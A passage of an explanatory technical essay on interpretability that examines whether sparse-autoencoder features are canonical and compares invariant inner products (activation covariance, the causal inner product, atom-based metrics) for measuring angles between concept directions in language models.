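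One test of completeness inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others raised it because they repeated what was already there. The cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and those of the smaller autoencoder predicted fairly well whether the latent would reduce or raise the error. In one GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart among the 768 of the next smaller one, using a similarity threshold of 0.7. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure," and the smaller autoencoder reconstructed text with that phrase noticeably worse.

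Researchers tested whether an autoencoder's latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. The second autoencoder approximated 49,152 decoder vectors as combinations drawn from a set of 2,304 vectors, using about four for each. A latent for Albert Einstein became a combination of units for science, fame, Germany and a few other themes. Given descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini identified the latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the combinations leave out much of the information in those vectors.

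The sparsity penalty is one reason to expect such compounds. Suppose the data contain three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every combination, but a blue square then needs two active latents. An autoencoder with nine latents can assign one to each combination, so that a blue square needs only one. The penalty favours the nine latents, even though the six are closer to what most people would call the basic features.

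The cosine thresholds in these experiments depend on the dot product. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploring the data, so the exact number of missing latents is partly conventional. The central result doesn't depend on that number. All the GPT-2 autoencoders used the same activations in the same coordinates, so no choice of gauge could make them agree. Each autoencoder's feature list would pass a purist's test, and a pragmatist can't choose among the lists based on how the language model was trained, because they all share the same model.

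Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they don't claim to have ruled out canonical units.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) claims to have found such units by changing the inner product. It argues that hidden vectors are defined only up to an invertible linear map, so there is no special reason to use the ordinary dot product. This overstates how freely the residual stream of a given RMSNorm transformer can be reparameterized.

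One proposed inner product is uᵀ·(B·Bᵀ)⁻¹·v, where the columns of B are the candidate units. It is invariant under every invertible linear map of the activations because the units change with them. But if there are as many units as dimensions, any linearly independent set of units is exactly orthogonal under this inner product, which makes orthogonality too easy to achieve. For example, the units (1, 0) and (1, 1) are at 45 degrees by the dot product but at a right angle by this one. With many more units than dimensions, near-orthogonality is no longer automatic and can count as evidence.

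Hu and colleagues report that large enough autoencoders find units that explain 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and they classify 99.8 percent of the units as stable. Stability here means that sparse combinations of the units can be told apart, which follows from how sparse the combinations are and how nearly orthogonal the units are. It doesn't mean that a second autoencoder of a different size would find the same units. Hu and colleagues argue that an autoencoder's size has to match the amount of data, which would explain why smaller ones miss features. To answer the objection about uniqueness, they would need to train several autoencoders above that size and show that they find the same units.

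## Invariant measurements made by choosing a standard description

Hu and colleagues compute their proposed inner product from vectors that change along with the activations, so it gives the same angles after any invertible map. Gauge fixing, which physicists also use, relies on the same idea. The researcher states a rule that picks one member of each orbit and always measures that member.

Suppose the one-neuron network computes 4x and the input is 3. Across the orbit, the hidden activation b·x can be any nonzero number. If the rule is to use the weights with b = 1, someone who receives (2, 2) and someone who receives (40, 0.1) both convert their network to (4, 1) and report an activation of 3. The same method works for any measurement, since networks in the same orbit have the same standard member. But the value depends on the rule:

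| Rule | Standard weights (a, b) | Hidden activation |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | (4, 1) | 3 |
| a = 1 | (1, 4) | 12 |
| a and b equal in size | (2, 2) or (−2, −2) | 6 or −6 |

With b = 1 the activation is the input, and with a = 1 it is the output. Balancing the weights leaves two settings, so only the size of the activation, 6, is well defined. A rule doesn't have to pick a single setting if the measurement is the same for every setting it allows.

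### Cosines from the covariance of activations

To make cosines invariant, it is enough to fix the description up to a rotation. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations at some reading point, and assume the activations vary in every direction, so that Σ has an inverse. Take uᵀ·Σ⁻¹·v as the inner product of two displacements u and v. Their cosine is then

uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

An invertible map A turns u into Au, v into Av and Σ into AΣAᵀ. The new inner product is

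(Au)ᵀ·(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹·(Av) = uᵀ·Aᵀ·A⁻ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·A⁻¹·A·v = uᵀ·Σ⁻¹·v.

The squared lengths under the square root are inner products of the same kind, so they don't change either, and neither does the cosine.

Yao and colleagues show that no fixed inner product is invariant under reparameterization. Doubling every activation multiplies a fixed inner product by four, so only zero stays the same. The inner product defined by Σ⁻¹ is invariant because doubling the activations also divides Σ⁻¹ by four.

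One gets the same cosine by whitening the activations (multiplying them by Σ^(−½)) and then using the ordinary dot product. Cain calls whitening a canonical gauge. Carrington and colleagues had already proved a version of the result for word embeddings. They used a similar form of whitening, which requires the matrix V of word vectors to satisfy V·Vᵀ = I. The only changes this still allows are rotations and reflections, which don't affect the cosines.

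If two classes of activations differ on average by u, the least-squares probe that separates them is proportional to Σ⁻¹u. This cosine between u and v is the correlation between the outputs of their two probes over the data. The cosine between two probes, computed with Σ in place of Σ⁻¹, is also the correlation between their outputs.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, first asked which concepts should be at right angles. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other's value. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes.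 They define a causal inner product as one that puts separable concepts at right angles.

Such an inner product converts readouts to displacements, which invertible maps alone don't allow. Let p be the unembedding row for "queen" minus the row for "king". The dot product of p with the final hidden vector z is the log-odds of "queen" over "king", so p is a readout. A good steering vector for gender should raise these log-odds without affecting separable concepts, such as whether the word starts with a capital letter. If M is the matrix of a causal inner product, M·p is a steering vector of this kind. Adding it to z changes the log-odds for a separable concept with readout q by qᵀ·M·p, which is zero by the definition of a causal inner product.

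Finding M by measuring thousands of concepts would be impractical, so Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly chosen word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, counting each token once. If a causal inner product exists and there are enough separable concepts, C⁻¹ is one.

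Matrices other than C⁻¹ also put the concept directions at right angles. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, and the right angles impose d(d−1)/2 conditions, which leaves d free numbers. These numbers set the relative lengths of the concept directions. The researchers say they have no principle for choosing them and use C⁻¹ for convenience. The choice matters for any direction that mixes concepts. If two concepts lie along the axes and M is diagonal with entries m₁ and m₂, the concepts are at a right angle whatever those entries are. But the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), which can be anything between −1 and 1.

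The proof of invariance resembles the one for Σ. When A multiplies z, A⁻ᵀ multiplies the unembedding rows, so p becomes A⁻ᵀp, q becomes A⁻ᵀq and C becomes A⁻ᵀ·C·A⁻¹. The new inner product is

(A⁻ᵀp)ᵀ·(A·C⁻¹·Aᵀ)·(A⁻ᵀq) = pᵀ·C⁻¹·q.

Adding the same vector to every unembedding row, which softmax also allows, changes neither the differences nor C.

For displacements u and v of z, the matching inner product is uᵀ·C·v, which is invariant because (Au)ᵀ·(A⁻ᵀ·C·A⁻¹)·(Av) = uᵀ·C·v. Adding u to z changes the score of token y by w(y)·u, where w(y) is the token's unembedding row. The cosine between u and v under this inner product is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the score changes they cause.

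### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a final vector of 4,096 entries. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capitalization and four pairs of languages. Each concept had 4 to 63 pairs of words that differ in that concept.

They first checked whether each concept has a direction. They left out each word pair in turn, computed the concept's direction from the other pairs, and measured how far the left-out pair's difference extended along it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

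Under the inner product C⁻¹, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The larger values were mostly between related concepts, such as the ten for verb forms or the four for languages.

They also used the conversion to build steering vectors. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next token was "king". Adding a large enough multiple of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely token and pushed "king" out of the top five. Adding the vector hardly changed the log-odds of "King" over "king".

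This last result is not fully independent of the comparison of concepts, because both measure the same kind of inner product. The team averaged the row differences over all the word pairs for gender and rescaled the result to get a direction p̄. They then added a multiple of C⁻¹p̄ to the final hidden vector, after which only the unembedding acts. Here only one pair of words, "King" and "king", represents capitalization. If q is the difference between their rows, the change in log-odds is exactly qᵀ·C⁻¹·p̄ times the strength of the intervention. A harder test would add the vector at an earlier layer, but the researchers leave intermediate layers to future work.

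The causal inner product is still in use. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies the corresponding change of coordinates before defining attributes as directions.

### Three cosines for the same two vectors

In this example, the displacements at the final hidden vector are u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). The activations have variances of 1 and 4, and the unembedding rows have variances of 1 and 9, with uncorrelated coordinates in both cases. The last column gives the cosine after the matrix D, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), changes the coordinates.

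| Inner product | Calculation | Cosine | Cosine after D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | (1 − 1)/2 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Activation covariance, Σ⁻¹ | (1 − ¼)/(1 + ¼) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unembedding covariance, C | (1 − 9)/(1 + 9) | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Both covariance-based cosines are invariant under every invertible map, but one is 0.6, which indicates that u and v are similar, and the other is −0.8, which indicates that they are nearly opposite. The two results are consistent because the cosines measure different things. The first is the correlation between the probes for u and v on the model's activations. The second means that tokens whose scores rise when u is added tend to be those whose scores fall when v is added.

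A vocabulary of four tokens with the rows (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) has the covariance C in the example. Adding u changes the tokens' scores by 4, −2, 2 and −4, and adding v changes them by −2, 4, −4 and 2. The correlation between the two lists of changes is −0.8.

Any sum of positive multiples of Σ⁻¹ and C is also an invariant inner product, because both change by the same rule when the activations change. Σ⁻¹ plus 3/32 of C gives u and v a cosine of 0, and other multiples give every other value between −0.8 and 0.6.

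The ordinary dot product at the final vector of an RMSNorm transformer is also invariant under the architecture's own reparameterizations, once we divide out the final gains. A purist who requires only this invariance must therefore accept at least three angles between the same pair of vectors.

### Whether near-orthogonality is evidence

An invariant measurement can also be uninformative. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the causal inner product from pairs of words to categories. It assigned vectors to categories such as "animal" and "mammal" in Gemma 2B, whose final vector has 2,048 entries, and reported that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". It also reported that the vectors for a category's members form the corners of a polytope,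 such as a triangle for three members.

Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, replied that whitening would produce these patterns in almost any high-dimensional space. They first consider a vocabulary small enough for whitening to put all the token vectors at right angles. Suppose there are six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors have length 1. Invent a category that contains a, b and c, and represent it by their average. Its dot product with a is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is also 1/3, so it is orthogonal to the difference between a and the category. The categories could be pure nonsense and the pattern would still hold. (The published example uses the sum of the three vectors, for which the dot product with the difference would be −2, but taking the average repairs it.)

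Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the model has dimensions, so the token vectors cannot all be exactly orthogonal. Random directions in n dimensions are still nearly orthogonal, because their cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma 2B, the standard deviation is about 0.022.

After whitening, the average of w(y)·w(y)ᵀ over the vocabulary is the identity matrix. If the vectors also have equal lengths, the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each token with itself, is exactly 1/n, the smallest possible value. This is true of any vocabulary, whatever the model learned, so only the pattern of which pairs depart from a right angle can carry information.

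Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on three controls:

- Words for emotions, sorted into groups. The vectors for joy were about as orthogonal to sadness as the animal vectors had been to one another, although the critics expected opposites to have negative cosines.
- Five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects. These also showed the right angles and the polytopes.
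- A random, untrained unembedding matrix. The same geometry appeared here too.

The emotions are the weakest of these controls. Words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts, so it isn't obvious that their vectors should point in opposite directions. The critics add that steering both ways is impossible when opposites are orthogonal, but one could still do it by adding or subtracting the difference between the joy and sadness vectors.

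A reader of an earlier version, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, questioned whether words chosen by ChatGPT are random enough for the nonsense categories. That doubt doesn't apply to the most damaging control, the untrained matrix. A pattern that appears without training can't be evidence of what training produced. The polytopes are also weak evidence, because any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle.

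Golechha and colleagues call the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", but this objection doesn't apply to the 2023 paper's test with left-out word pairs, which checks whether directions agree. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so an untrained matrix should fail that test. The test supports the existence of concept directions, though it doesn't show that C⁻¹ is the right way to measure the angles between them.

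Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) didn't answer these criticisms in their conference slides for the paper on categories, but they did include a relevant control. It compares results for WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, with results for shuffled vectors.

Shuffled controls can be more or less demanding. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes small trees of 15 concepts from WordNet and compares the geometry of Gemma's unembedding vectors with a theoretical prediction. One control shuffles vectors across the whole vocabulary, so each tree receives mostly unrelated words. Another shuffles them only within a tree. Beating the first control might show only that the words in a tree are related, while beating the second would show that the vectors reflect the words' arrangement in the hierarchy.

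### The interaction basis

A standard description can also depend on what the network does with its activations. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) argues that networks have more redundancy than their architecture implies. The paper looks for weight changes that preserve the network's outputs on its training data, even if they alter its outputs on other inputs, and identifies three sources of this redundancy.

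Activations may be linearly dependent. If h₂ is always twice h₁ on the training data, a later neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ computes (w₁ + 2w₂)·h₁, so the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) are equivalent.

The gradients passed back to a layer may also be linearly dependent. For example, if later layers respond only to h₁ + h₂, earlier weights can add any amount to h₁ and subtract it from h₂ without changing the output.

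Finally, several ReLU units may be active on exactly the same inputs. ReLU units normally can't be mixed, but if two units' totals always have the same sign, we can replace the second total with the sum of the two. The sum also has that sign, so the next layer can undo the change.

The interaction basis is a set of coordinates designed to be invariant to the first two kinds of freedom, those of activations and gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues expect features described in these coordinates to interact more sparsely and be easier to interpret.

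They also propose an effective parameter count, which measures how many parameters a network really uses. It depends on how quickly the volume of nearly equivalent weight settings shrinks as the permitted difference in outputs decreases. In simple cases it equals the number of weights minus the number of free directions. The one-neuron network has two weights and one free direction, so its effective count is 1, which matches the single product a·b. They conjecture that a fully invariant description of a network would need exactly this many parameters.

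A companion paper from the same year tested a modified version, the local interaction basis. In small networks trained on modular addition and CIFAR-10, its features interacted more sparsely than those from principal component analysis, which uses the directions of greatest variance. It brought no substantial improvement on language models, and the researchers concluded that it wasn't ready for use on them. Several of the researchers then turned to parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts instead of looking for better coordinates for its activations.

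That outcome is evidence against the expectation that removing redundancy makes a network easier to understand, at least for the redundancy this method removes. The description can still be complicated after the arbitrary choices have been removed.

### Attention without coordinates

A researcher can use only quantities that every member of an orbit shares, instead of selecting one member. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) proposes this for attention, inspired by a method physicists use to rewrite gauge theories in invariant variables.

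| What is arbitrary | Invariant replacement |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the token vectors X (one row per token) | X·Xᵀ, the dot products between tokens |
| Coordinates of queries and keys | W_Qᵀ·W_K |
| Coordinates of values | W_O·W_V |

They treat the queries and keys as free only up to O(d_head), because they apply the same matrix to both. The larger group GL(d_head) also leaves W_Qᵀ·W_K unchanged, so their replacement still works. Rotary encoding, which they leave out of their main formulas, would require the product W_Qᵀ·T(s)·W_K for every distance s between tokens.

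The proposal prevents reporting an angle that depends on a head's arbitrary coordinates, but the resulting description isn't always compact. For a stream of width 4,096 and a head of width 128, W_Q and W_K together have about 1 million entries, while their product has about 17 million. For a text of 100,000 tokens, X has about 410 million entries, while X·Xᵀ has about 5 billion distinct entries. The extra entries are redundant, and storing them separately would restore some of the bulk the proposal aims to remove.

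François and Ravera present a mathematical framework without experiments, so there is no evidence yet that it makes attention easier to train or interpret.

### An inner product built from atoms

The causal inner product takes its standard from the unembedding, whereas Hu and colleagues take theirs from the units that make up the activations, which they call atoms. They argue that atoms should be orthogonal and have equal lengths because their order is arbitrary and there is no reason to treat any of them differently. This assumption, like the choice of C⁻¹ among the causal inner products, fixes lengths that orthogonality leaves undetermined. But an arbitrary order doesn't imply equal lengths, just as planets can be listed in any order and still differ in size.

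Their main evidence for this inner product is that the angles it gives between representations centre on 90 degrees in models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families, while the ordinary angles don't.

Some of this correction may follow from the formula. Whitening a set of vectors by its own average of b·bᵀ makes their average squared length d, while the squared length of the average vector is at most 1. The average dot product between pairs is therefore at most 1/d of the average squared length. If the angles and the inner product come from the same vectors, we should expect angles centred near 90 degrees whether or not the vectors are fundamental units.

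### How to choose between standards

Invariance doesn't determine which standard to use, so the choice has to rest on other criteria. One is whether a standard predicts the effects of interventions. At the final hidden vector, the cosine based on C always equals the correlation between two vectors' effects on the scores, but this may not reflect how similarly they affect behaviour. In the example with four tokens, suppose the model gives almost all the probability to (1, 3) and (−1, 3). Adding either u or v then raises the log-odds of the first token over the second by 2, although the cosine between u and v is −0.8.

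Weighting the tokens by their probabilities when computing C gives another invariant inner product, under which the cosine in this case is 1. For small interventions at the final vector, this inner product would better predict what the model will write next, but the angles would then depend on the prompt. To compare standards at an earlier layer, researchers could add pairs of vectors there and check which standard's cosine best predicts how similarly the two vectors in each pair affect the model's answers.

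Another criterion is repeatability. C is computed from the weights alone, so anyone with the same model gets the same value, but Σ also depends on the text. If a different collection of text gave the two coordinates variances of 1 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 4, the cosine between u and v would change from 0.6 to −0.6 with no change to the network. With 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, and its inverse magnifies errors in the directions where activations vary least. A researcher should therefore report the text used and check that a second sample gives similar angles. For claims about more than one model, the angles should also agree across training runs.

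Simplicity can also be a reason to prefer one standard over another, for instance if one lets a researcher explain the same behaviour with fewer features or fewer interactions between them. The effective parameter count is a possible benchmark, though how large a difference in outputs to ignore is still an open question. A researcher who is free to choose any coordinates can easily make a description simple, as Wentworth's argument about sparsity showed. Simplicity is better evidence when a fixed rule produces the coordinates and the simple description also predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs.

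These criteria can conflict. Carrington and colleagues point out that their whitened word embeddings are mathematically natural but needn't score best on tests of word similarity. As an alternative, they search the orbit for the embedding that scores best. Because the search selects for a high score, that score is no longer evidence for the chosen geometry, and the researcher would need to test the embedding on tasks not used in the search.
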